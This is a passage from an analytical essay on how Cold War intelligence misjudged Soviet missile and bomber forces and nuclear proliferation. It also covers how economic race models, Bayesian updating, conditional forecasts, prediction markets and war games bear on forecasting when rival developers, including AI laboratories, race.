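| October 1966 | 800–1,200 ICBMs by mid-1976 | 1,601, the limit under an arms agreement |

In August 1960 the analysts admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of how fast the Soviets were making ICBMs, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. They also disagreed about why the Soviets had stopped testing the missile for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought that the missile worked and the Soviets were deploying it, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought that it had problems. The missile did have problems, and the Soviets were waiting for a better design.

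In 1961, satellite photographs settled how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. The large reduction in the US estimate came in September. Belfield dates the correction to June, but the June estimate still forecast up to 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1964. By September, the United States had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four.

The errors of the next few years are much less well known. From 1963, American analysts counted existing Soviet missiles accurately but forecast too few new ones year after year. Even the Air Force, which had been alarmed in 1961, expected no more than 900 ICBMs by 1970. The Soviet force had reached nearly 700 by mid-1967. Yusuf's survey omits these underestimates because it gives the size of the force as 209 until the end of the decade.

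### Did the false alarm bring American missiles forward?

Belfield suggests that fear of a missile gap led the United States to develop and stockpile ICBMs around five years earlier than it otherwise would have. The Soviets began their own build-up about five years after the alarm, and he takes that as a guide to when the Americans would otherwise have built theirs.

Alarm about a missile gap in late 1957 could have affected only the last year of the development of Atlas, the first American ICBM. The Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority in 1954, and President Eisenhower put the ICBM programme ahead of all other research and development in 1955. Atlas first flew, and failed, in June 1957. The first successful Soviet ICBM test came more than two months after that flight, and the Gaither Report, in which a panel of advisers warned of a missile gap, came nearly five months after it. The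 first fully successful American test came in November 1958.

American radar in Turkey began to detect Soviet missile tests in 1954 and 1955, and the Soviets went on to test an ICBM successfully before the Americans did. The two countries really were racing to develop the missile, and the Americans were wrong only about how many the Soviets would then build.

Belfield's suggestion is more plausible for the stockpile, since fear of hundreds of Soviet missiles was an obvious reason to buy more American ones. But five years still looks too long, because it implies that the United States would have developed Atlas at top priority and then left it unused until the Soviets deployed missiles in large numbers. The Soviet build-up may also have been partly a response to the American one, so it might also have come later if the Americans had waited. Belfield points out that the Americans didn't slow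 down between 1960 and 1962, when the missile gap turned out to be imaginary. An effect of a year or two on the number of missiles, and of some months at most on the first one, would fit these dates better, though that too is a rough guess.

### Why the analysts were wrong

Soviet secrecy was behind nearly all of these errors, but whether an estimate was too high or too low depended on what the analysts assumed when they had no facts.

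American analysts often assumed that the Soviets would want what Americans wanted. American bombers needed tankers to reach the Soviet Union and return, so analysts expected the Soviets to build hundreds of tankers. The Soviets were more worried about the American and allied forces stationed around their borders, so they spent their money on shorter-range bombers and missiles. In 1963 American analysts still admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for this. Because of their assumption, their estimate for tankers was twelve times too high, and their estimate for medium bombers was less than half the true number.

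Worst-case planning pushed the other estimates up. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, describes the reasoning that underestimating a threat could lose a war, while overestimating it would only mean spending more than necessary on defense. He objects that this treats the rival's plans as fixed. Analysts almost never considered that the Soviets might be building weapons in response to American ones, so they overlooked the risk that an American buildup could prompt a Soviet one.

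Institutional interest also affected estimates. The Air Force, which operated the American bombers and ICBMs, made the highest estimates of Soviet ones. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made lower and more accurate estimates.

A dispute over the size of the Soviet armed forces shows how this worked without anyone lying. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his armed forces had 3.6 million men. American intelligence had estimated 4.3 million. Each American service had estimated the strength of its Soviet counterpart, and when the CIA asked the services to justify their numbers in detail, they often couldn't. The agencies eventually agreed that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct".

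The most damaging mistake was probably confusing what a country could do with what it meant to do. The Soviets could have built several hundred ICBMs by 1961 but chose not to. In the mid-1960s, analysts instead underestimated Soviet intentions, assuming that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles for "a satisfactory deterrent".

Forecasts of which countries would get the bomb suffered from the same confusion. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Knox and Squassoni (2021) contrast this with a Defense Department memo from earlier that year, which discussed why a country might decide against the bomb, including its cost and a lack of military need. The memo predicted eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve, compared with the nine that exist today.

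### Is there a general bias?

Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that when one confident prediction fails, it is hard to tell bad judgement from bad luck, so we have to check many predictions together to learn much about bias. Several researchers have done this for nuclear weapons programmes, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

Yusuf reviewed six decades of forecasts and found them far too pessimistic overall, and independent experts did worse than intelligence agencies. Analysts had suspected every country that went on to build a bomb, but their dates were inaccurate. The Soviet Union built its bomb earlier than expected, China's progress surprised American intelligence, and India first tested later than expected.

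The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American estimates of 16 countries' nuclear progress, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery found that the United States had overestimated just over half of them, nine in all, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. The abstract of *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper with the same subtitle as Montgomery and Adam Mount's 2014 article *Misestimation*, calls the American record "uneven".

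Analysts did better in *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), which covers close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80% of those that could be checked were correct, and accuracy improved greatly after the late 1950s. But most countries never try to build a bomb, so an analyst who always predicted that they wouldn't would usually be right.

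These studies can all be right, because they count different things. Yusuf includes public warnings about how many countries would get the bomb, while *Learning to Predict Proliferation* covers American intelligence assessments of what particular countries intended. The period also matters because the worst American exaggerations came before about 1962.

Some forecasts are also hard to score. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, reports that in 1969 British intelligence predicted India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a nuclear device five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct but not very useful.

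The same study found that the agencies habitually exaggerated the risk only when they expected an arms race, in which one country's programme would provoke another's. Two countries are a small sample, but the bomber and missile gaps fit the pattern. The Soviet bomb doesn't, because analysts underestimated the progress of the country they most feared.

A reader of *Are you really in a race?* objected that Belfield had based his lessons on two false alarms and mentioned only in passing cases where states underestimated a rival, such as the Soviet bomb. Belfield agreed that his cases couldn't show which error was more common. He meant them to prompt people who think they are in a race to stop and check. He suspected that overestimates were more common, since governments are fearful and armed forces want money.

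His reply is fair, and a warning doesn't need a representative sample. But it means we can't use the two cases to estimate how likely any particular alarm is to be false.

The limited evidence from outside the United States also includes serious false alarms. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Garthoff adds that Soviet intelligence seems to have considerably exaggerated Western forces and hostility.

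The record doesn't show that governments consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate their rivals. It does suggest that large forecasts deserve particular doubt when they are made just after a rival has shown it can do something new. American analysts had expected the Soviet ICBM at about the right time, and badly overestimated Soviet progress only after they had seen the missile fly.

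## How does belief in a rival change the pace of development?

Believing in a rival usually makes a developer work faster, whether or not the rival exists. But the developer may slow down or give up if the rival seems too far ahead to catch. Economists have modeled both cases mathematically, mostly to study firms and patents, and other researchers have adapted these models to dangerous technologies.

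### A simple model of a race

One of the standard models comes from Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*. Firms compete for a reward that goes only to the first to succeed, and the others get nothing. For rival states we have to add a loss, because the physicists who warned Roosevelt weren't afraid of missing a prize. They were afraid of a German bomb. The model then needs six quantities:

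- *h* is the developer's hazard rate per year.
- *c(h)* is the yearly cost of working at that rate.
- *V* is what the developer gains by finishing first.
- *L* is what it loses if the rival finishes first.
- *r* is the rival's hazard rate.
- *d* is the discount rate, which makes later gains and losses count for less.

Until somebody wins, the developer can expect to gain *hV*, lose *rL* and pay *c(h)* per year. The chance that nobody has won after *t* years is e^(−(h + r)t), and discounting shrinks whatever happens then by a further factor of e^(−dt). Adding up all the years gives:

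expected payoff = (hV − rL − c(h)) ÷ (d + h + r)

Suppose that V = 10, L = 30 and d = 0.1. Let the yearly cost be 100h², so that doubling the speed quadruples the bill. The rival, if there is one, has r = 0.2 and would need five years on average. The developer picks the *h* with the highest expected payoff. If it is sure whether it has a rival, that is:

h = √((d + r)² + (V(d + r) + rL) ÷ 100) − (d + r)

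Without a rival, *r* is zero and the best speed is √0.02 − 0.1, or about 0.041. With a rival, it is √0.18 − 0.3, or about 0.124. A developer that isn't sure whether it has a rival must choose one speed for both situations, so it averages the two payoffs, weighted by how likely it thinks each situation is.

| Believed chance of a rival | Best *h* | Expected years to finish, if nobody else does first | Yearly cost |
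|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.041 | 24 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.046 | 22 | 0.21 |
| 27% | 0.054 | 18 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.070 | 14 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.124 | 8 | 1.54 |

A developer that is certain it has a rival works three times as fast as one that is certain it has none. It spends nine times as much a year and about three times as much in total, which makes this a small crash programme.

The developer's speed depends only on what it believes. If it is certain it has a rival, it finishes in about 8 years instead of 24, even if the rival doesn't exist. If the rival is real, the technology arrives sooner, after about 3 years on average, because two projects are trying to build it.

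Most of the acceleration comes from fear of what the rival would do after winning. If losing the race meant only missing the prize (L = 0), certainty that a rival exists would shorten the expected development time only from 24 years to about 22.

A developer may also race when it would prefer that nobody did. If it is certain to have a rival, its best possible payoff is about −15, but it races anyway because doing nothing would give −20. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds something similar among firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

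With these numbers, overestimating a rival is a worse mistake than underestimating one, contrary to what worst-case planners assume. Racing a rival that doesn't exist lowers the developer's payoff by 3.1, from a gain of 1.7 to a loss of about 1.3. Ignoring a real rival lowers it by 2.0, because even an all-out effort would raise the chance of beating the rival only from 17% to 38%. If L were 100 instead of 30, ignoring the rival would be slightly worse. The argument for assuming the worst therefore can't be settled in general, because it depends on how bad losing would be and how much racing would help.

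The model also assumes that developers spend money as they work and stop once somebody wins. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, which Lee and Wilde were revising, firms pay everything at the start. Each firm then invests less when it has more rivals, because its money is more likely to be wasted. Lee and Wilde found that two of Loury's conclusions depended on how he had specified the costs. The Manhattan Project fell between the two models, because it spent most of its money building plants before they had produced anything.

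### What a rival's silence should change

The developer should also keep revising its belief. Suppose it starts with even odds that a rival exists, and the rival's success would be visible, as a bombed city would be. Five years pass and nothing happens. A real rival with r = 0.2 would have a 37% chance of not succeeding in that time. If there is no rival, silence is certain. The chance that a rival exists is now:

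(0.5 × 0.37) ÷ (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 27%

According to the table, the developer should now slow down, reducing *h* from 0.070 to 0.054. After ten silent years, the chance of a rival would have fallen to 12%.

Silence is much weaker evidence if the developer might have missed the rival's success. With only a 50% chance of noticing it, five quiet years would lower the odds to 41%, and with no chance of noticing it, the odds wouldn't change. Groves objected to the British reports on Germany for this reason. But a factory on the scale of Oak Ridge is hard to hide, so not finding one should have lowered his estimate considerably.

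The calculation also overstates how much the absence of a rival bomb reveals in the early years. It assumes a constant hazard rate, which means a project that hasn't yet succeeded is as likely to do so in its first year as in its fifth. No project that started in 1939 could have produced a bomb in 1940, so the absence of German bombs that year was no evidence either way.

Rivals may also be silent because the technology is harder than everyone thought. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) studies firms that don't know how hard an invention is. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, invest less and may drop out.

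### When a rival discourages effort

In Lee and Wilde's model, no firm can be ahead. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models memoryless because what a firm has already learned doesn't affect how hard it works now. To see how a rival can discourage a firm, we need a model of a race with several steps.

Suppose two developers progress at the same speed, but one needs three more breakthroughs and the other needs only one. The follower wins only if it makes the next three breakthroughs in a row, which has a one-in-eight chance. That chance may not justify the cost of three breakthroughs, so the follower may reasonably stop trying. If it does, the leader has less reason to hurry.

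Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found, in a more general model, that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower draws level.

According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny head start can make a follower give up if both firms would lose money by racing to the end and the follower has no way to jump ahead. In an earlier model, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. So a race may be fastest when two developers believe they are level, and it may slow down when both can see that one has won.

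Laboratory experiments support only part of this. In one test of the 1987 model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of people compete in patent races and got results closer to the theory. Players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when following. But followers may have ways to catch up other than working harder. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) let participants choose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe kind.

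The discouragement models also assume that finishing second is worth little or nothing, which was not true of the atomic bomb. A British bomb could have deterred Germany from using its own even if Germany had finished first, and the Soviet Union began its crash programme only after losing the race. Heisenberg's discouragement in 1941 fits the models because he was thinking about a bomb that could affect that war, and one that came too late would have been worthless for that purpose.

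Another reason a developer may slow down is to learn from a rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that firms may delay releasing AI for this reason, although the advantage of being first can lead them to release it too early.

### What a rival's behaviour reveals about the problem

A rival's progress is a setback for a developer trying to win the race, but it can also be encouraging evidence that the technology is feasible. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, sums up this encouragement as "If you can do that, why not me?"

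A rival's progress can greatly encourage a developer. Suppose the first stage of a project is either easy, taking two years on average, or hard, taking twenty. A developer that hasn't started yet thinks these are equally likely, so it expects the stage to take 11 years. Then a rival finishes the stage within a year of starting. This has a 39% chance of happening if the stage is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard, so the developer should now be 89% confident that it is easy. Its expected time drops to four years. Although the rival is a stage ahead, the developer may find the project more attractive than before.

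Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, extended this to rivals who hide their results. Each of two firms has private evidence about whether a project will work, and can see only whether the other is still trying. The longer a rival stays in, the more this suggests that its evidence is good, so each firm keeps going partly because the other does. When one quits, the other realises that the rival's evidence was worse than it had assumed. It may then quit at once and regret not quitting sooner. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse". They mention "fifth generation" computers as a possible example of rivals abandoning a line of research together. Japanese, American, British and European programmes all pursued these computers in the 1980s and gave up in the early 1990s.

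By this reasoning, two projects could keep each other going for years when neither has good evidence that the technology is possible. A false belief in a rival could sustain a single project in the same way. If the Americans thought that capable German physicists were working hard on a bomb, they had reason both to fear a German bomb and to think a bomb would work. Wellerstein suggests that in 1942 American confidence fed the fear of Germany, which is the reverse effect. Both effects could have occurred at once, with each belief strengthening the other without any new information from Germany.

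Rivals also choose what to reveal. Kocourek, in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm gains from announcing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already announced one. The purpose is to persuade the rival to give up.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies what happens when an AI laboratory finds evidence that its model has a dangerous ability and warns the people who can defend against it. A competitor learns from the warning that the danger is real, which is a reason for caution. But dangerous abilities are more common in advanced models, so the competitor also learns that the laboratory may be ahead, and it sometimes responds by speeding up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. If the lead were too large to close, the warning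 would discourage the competitor. Ding gives one real case of a quick reaction to news of progress, though not to a safety warning. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

### Is it safer to know how far a rival has got?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) argue in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, though one might expect it to prevent unnecessary races. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works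 as intended. If the AI doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

The teams also have some degree of enmity, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the best levels are fairly simple (none can go above 1):

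- If nobody knows any team's capability, both choose μ ÷ 2.
- If each knows only its own capability, it chooses half of that capability.
- If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals the gap between them.

The formulas in the paper then give these probabilities of disaster:

| Maximum capability, *μ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
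| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When capabilities are public, the leader rushes whenever the other team is close behind. When they are private, only a weak team rushes, and it wins only if the other team is also weak, which happens less often. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. Public information can be safer when there is less enmity. If enmity and *μ* are both 0.5, the risk is 67% with public capabilities and 78% with private ones.

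These teams know exactly how much speed they gain by giving up safety, and the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They use a number called decisiveness, *m*, to describe how reliably the better performer wins:

chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

When decisiveness (m) is 0, each side has an even chance of winning, regardless of who leads. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 65% of the time at m = 6 and 99% of the time at m = 50. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous because a small gain in speed is worth more. Public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the main numerical example, private information becomes safer above about m = 6. The earlier warning about too much information therefore applies mainly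 to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give are weaker than their mathematics. They treat the American missile build-up, including the first American missile test of 1958, as a case of a state rushing because it privately believed it was far behind. But Atlas had been a top priority since 1954, well before the alarm about a missile gap. They also suggest that physicists kept publishing about fission in 1939 and 1940 because progress was still too uncertain for a race, but publishing was normal practice for physicists.

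*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a technology that could destroy them both. Both would prefer to stop, but each notices only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, both may keep racing until disaster because neither expects its own restraint to have an effect in time. They may also do so if each thinks it very likely that the other would not stop under any circumstances.

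At some levels of trust, faster detection at first makes it harder for firms to stop racing. A firm loses little by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms do this, neither stops. In one of the paper's numerical examples, two firms can agree to stop together when detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, if the model's time units are read as years. The agreement fails when detection takes between about seven months and 2.3 years. Below seven months, stopping works again because a firm can stop first and expect its rival to respond quickly.

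In their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again as they like. Hidden progress makes restraint harder there because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can react. This doesn't really contradict Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams choose how much risk to take only once, after learning about capabilities, so information can't help them cooperate. In a long race, where each side can respond to the other, seeing what a rival is doing can make restraint possible.

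### What the models leave out

In most of these models, a rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. But a rival that learns mainly by copying does depend on the leader, as the Soviet project partly did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the effect for two countries that agree to pause AI development while the follower is six months behind and might continue in secret. The follower would need 6 months to catch up if none of its progress had come from copying, 7.6 months if 41% had, and 12 months if 81% had, because a leader that has stopped gives it less and less to copy. A leader that speeds up because it fears a rival that copies may therefore make that rival faster too.

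The models also assume that each side holds a single belief about its rival. Szilard, Briggs and Bush disagreed so much in 1941 that no single probability describes what "the United States" believed. Some of the people who supply these beliefs also gain from them, as the US Air Force did when it forecast large numbers of Soviet bombers. The equation treats effort as a result of belief, but an organisation that already wants to build something has a reason to look for a rival.

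The equation also leaves out momentum. According to the table, a developer that goes from even odds of a rival to none should cut its yearly spending by about two thirds. The Americans made no such cut in 1944, when they lost most of their fear of Germany. One reason is that *V* had changed, since officials now wanted the bomb for use against Japan. Another is that the Americans had already paid for most of the plants, so finishing cost much less than starting again. We can include this saving in the equation by lowering the cost of further work from 100h² to 25h². A developer with no rival then chooses an *h* of 0.124, the same speed as one that is certain of a rival and still has to pay the full cost.

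## How can one forecast a date that depends on whether rivals race?

The simplest method is to make one forecast for a world with a race and another for a world without one, then weight each by how likely that world is. Suppose that a race has a probability of 0.6, and that the technology arrives by a given year with probability 0.7 if there is a race and 0.2 if there isn't:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50

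If the chance of a race falls to 0.2 and the other numbers stay the same, the total falls too:

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

The 0.7 and the 0.2 are conditional forecasts: each assumes that some other event does or doesn't happen. Writing them separately shows what people disagree about. A second forecaster might put the chance of a race at 0.2, and the chance of arrival at 0.9 with a race and 0.4 without. That also gives 0.50, but if a race began, the first forecaster would move to 0.7 and the second to 0.9. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown and filling in your own probabilities, since it is easier to correct a flawed model than to build a new one.

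### Mistaken races and races that stop

"A race" covers several situations with different effects on the date. The 0.7 above could be an average of three of them:

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of arrival by the given year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rivals race until one succeeds | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| One developer races a rival that doesn't exist | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| A race begins but stops early | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
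| No race | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.500 |

A mistaken race gets a lower figure than a real one because only one project is trying. Suppose better inspections make a race more likely to stop early, which moves 0.15 from the top row to the third. The total falls to about 0.46, although the chance that a race begins is still 0.6.

The effect of stopping a race depends on when it stops. Suppose the yearly chance of success is 20% during a race and 5% otherwise. The chance that the technology arrives within ten years is then 89% if the race lasts throughout, 64% if it stops after three years and 40% if it never starts. These figures assume that work returns to its old pace when fear of the rival ends, but work on the Manhattan Project did not.

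To get a single date, we must average the probabilities, not the dates. With those yearly chances, the technology has even odds of arriving within about 3 years in a lasting race and 13.5 years without one. Weighting these dates by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 7.3 years. But if we weight the probabilities the same way, the combined chance that the technology has arrived passes 50% just after year five.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

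A technology that looks close provokes races, so the 50-percentage-point difference between the 0.7 and the 0.2 doesn't show how much a race raises the chance of arrival. Physicists in Germany and Britain warned their governments in April 1939 because new measurements had made a chain reaction look likely. A forecaster who heard about those warnings should have expected a bomb sooner, even if the warnings themselves would have no effect.

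Suppose the technology is equally likely to be close or distant, and that nobody outside the laboratories knows which:

| | Chance of a race | Arrival with a race | Arrival without a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is close | 90% | 85% | 55% |
| Technology is distant | 30% | 25% | 15% |

These numbers reproduce the forecasts we started with. The chance of a race is 60%. Three quarters of races happen when the technology is close, so the chance of arrival given a race is 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 25% = 70%. Without a race it is 20%. But if something started a race regardless of how close the technology was, the chance would be the plain average of 85% and 25%, which is 55%. If something prevented a race, it would be 35%. The race itself therefore accounts for 20 points of the 50-point gap between the two forecasts, and the other 30 arise because races are more likely when the technology is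 close.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes the two quantities as P(Y | X), the chance of Y when we learn that X happened, and P(Y | do(X)), the chance of Y when somebody makes X happen.

This difference affects what we should conclude from a treaty. If a treaty cut the chance of a race by two-thirds in both rows, the overall chance of a race would fall from 0.6 to 0.2, as in the opening example. But the chance of arrival would fall only to 0.40, because the treaty would not make the technology more distant. The opening calculation gave 0.30, which would be right only if a race had become less likely because the technology looked further away.

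### What conditional prediction markets measure

In a conditional prediction market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if a race begins and the technology arrives by a chosen year. If no race begins, everyone gets their money back. A second market covers the case without a race.

In the example above, well-informed traders would pay 70 cents in the market that assumes a race and 20 cents in the other, even if they all knew that a race raises the probability by only 20 percentage points. Bets in the first market count only if a race happens, and a race usually means the technology was already close. More traders or more money wouldn't fix the gap, because 70 cents is the correct price for that contract.

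The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed choosing policies with such markets, has argued that the problem arises only when the people deciding know something that the traders don't. If the price already reflected everything officials knew about how close the technology was, traders would learn nothing more from a decision to race. Officials could help by trading in the market themselves or by publishing what they know. This is a good answer for a company choosing between two products but a weak one for an arms race, because governments act on secret intelligence that they would be unlikely to publish.

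A stronger remedy is for the government to commit to settling a small share of its decisions by lottery and to refund all bets on the rest. A lottery's result doesn't depend on how close the technology is, so in our example the prices would move to 55 and 35 cents, the causal figures. But if the government used the lottery for one decision in a hundred, traders would get a refund 99 times out of 100 and would have little reason to do research. The government would also have to carry out options it thought were mistakes when the lottery chose them.

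A government could, for example, randomise which of several equally good research proposals get extra money, though it could not randomise whether two states fear each other. The results would show how much the money speeds up the work, which is one way a race can bring a date forward.

Without randomisation, forecasters can ask separate questions for each level of technical progress. In our example, a race raises the chance of early arrival by 30 points when the technology is close and by 10 when it is distant, and the average is the correct 20. This works only if forecasters can identify and measure every important cause that races and early arrival share.

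### Statistical models of who seeks nuclear weapons

Political scientists have used the history of nuclear programmes to estimate which conditions make a state more likely to want a bomb. They record each country's circumstances in each year and look for patterns in what came next. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing it and acquiring a weapon. One of their methods was a hazard model, which in its usual form is:

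yearly chance of entering a stage ≈ baseline × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each *x* is a fact about the country, such as its income or whether it has a long-standing military rival, and each *b* is a weight that the researchers estimate from the data. Singh and Way found that states were more likely to move towards a bomb if they were more economically developed, faced more external threats, had no great power protecting them and were less integrated into the world economy.

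Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, studied two stages of proliferation, having a weapons programme and having a weapon. They used an index of resources, such as uranium deposits, electricity and trained engineers, to measure what each country could have built. Security concerns and technical capability helped to explain which states started programmes. Security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to explain which states had weapons.

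Both studies support the view that threats matter, and they draw on far more countries than the wartime comparison. But a state that picks fights may also want a bomb, and a nuclear programme can itself make enemies, so the weight on rivalry doesn't isolate its effect. The models also include whether a state had a rival, but not whether it believed the rival was building a bomb.

They are even less informative about the first bomb. Almost every state in the data was deciding after 1945, when everyone knew that a bomb worked. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, finds that sensitive help from more advanced nuclear states was an important factor in which states acquired weapons, and the first builder of a technology can't get such help.

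Researchers can check a model of this kind by giving it a country's figures from some past year and comparing its output with what the country did. This shows whether the model picks out the right countries, although the test is too easy if researchers used the same history to set the model's weights. Dates are harder to predict. Even if a model correctly put a country's yearly chance of getting a bomb at 3%, there would be about a one-in-four chance of the country getting one within 9 years and about a one-in-four chance of it taking more than 46.

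The date can also depend on what counts as having a bomb. In the 1980s American analysts asked whether North Korea would develop and test one. By the early 1990s, long before its first test in 2006, they said it had nuclear weapons because it had allegedly accumulated enough fissile material.

The closest thing to a real test of date forecasts used human judgement. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which states would have nuclear weapons 5, 10 and up to 25 years later. Specialists did better than generalists at this, though not at forecasting changes to national borders. This is encouraging, but again most of the forecasts were about countries copying an existing technology.

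### Conditional trees

Conditional trees are a method for finding which earlier events would most change a forecast of a distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute tried it on the question of whether AI would cause human extinction or something close to it by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews in which 21 AI experts and a few skilled general forecasters named events that would change their minds. The interviews produced 75 questions. Other forecasters then estimated the probability of the final outcome if each event happened and if it didn't.

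A question is useful if its answer would change the forecast a lot. We can measure its usefulness by how much the answer improves the forecaster's expected Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% about our technology will always score 0.25. One who first learns whether there is a race, and then says 70% or 20%, can expect to score 0.19. If the two forecasts had been 51% and 49%, learning about the race would have barely improved the expected score.

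By McCaslin and colleagues' own measure, questions from the trees that would resolve by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That result depends on the forecasters' own conditional estimates, so it shows that they expected to learn more from these questions, not that the questions made anyone's forecast more accurate. Nobody can check the final outcome until 2100. The method is still useful for a date that depends on a race, because it would show which signs of a race to watch for. But each branch of a tree is a conditional forecast, so the warning about cause applies there too.

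Only one of the two worlds happens, so one forecast in each conditional pair also can't be scored. A partial solution is to reward separate panels of good forecasters for predicting each other's answers, since they can expect aiming for the truth to be the easiest way to agree. In a randomised experiment on questions whose answers could be checked, this method worked about as well as ordinary scoring. But on a question about a world that never happens, the panels might share a mistake.

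Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, connected past counterfactuals to future forecasts in a similar way. They interviewed 15 experts on China, sorted American opinion into four schools and estimated the probabilities that each school would give. They then changed one past event at a time and recalculated. In a history where the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, the school most worried about China would have lowered its forecast of a Chinese military attack within ten years from 39% to 32%. None of the four changes turned a likely future into an unlikely one. They acknowledge that the probabilities were their own readings of what the experts believed, so the exercise tested which disagreements matter, not what would have happened.

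### War games

In a war game, people play the leaders of rival states and respond to each other's moves. The organisers supply a starting situation, each side's options, and rules or umpires to decide what happens. For a technology race, a game could show whether players start a crash programme after an ambiguous report about a rival, and whether they stop when a better report arrives. The left-hand column of a scenario table lists the probabilities of these choices, and statistics on past cases are little help in estimating them.

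Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green had students play the roles in real but disguised conflicts, such as labour disputes and takeover battles. Their decisions matched the real ones about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as predictions by people who had only read the descriptions. But his participants chose among a few possible decisions rather than estimating dates.

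A game can't supply the technical half of the forecast. If the umpires decide that a funded programme takes five years, the game's date will depend on that assumption. Games are also slow and expensive to repeat, so most produce a few stories rather than a probability. *The simulation manifesto*, a 2021 article by Lustick and Tetlock, argues for using simulation in geopolitical forecasting, where statistics alone have limits. A computer can run a simulated world thousands of times, but somebody still has to write its rules.

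### Scoring counterfactuals in worlds that can be rerun

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, set out in 2017 to measure how accurate counterfactual judgements are, in a programme called FOCUS (*Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings*). Intelligence agencies often conclude after a failure that another method would have worked, but there had been very little research on whether such conclusions are right.

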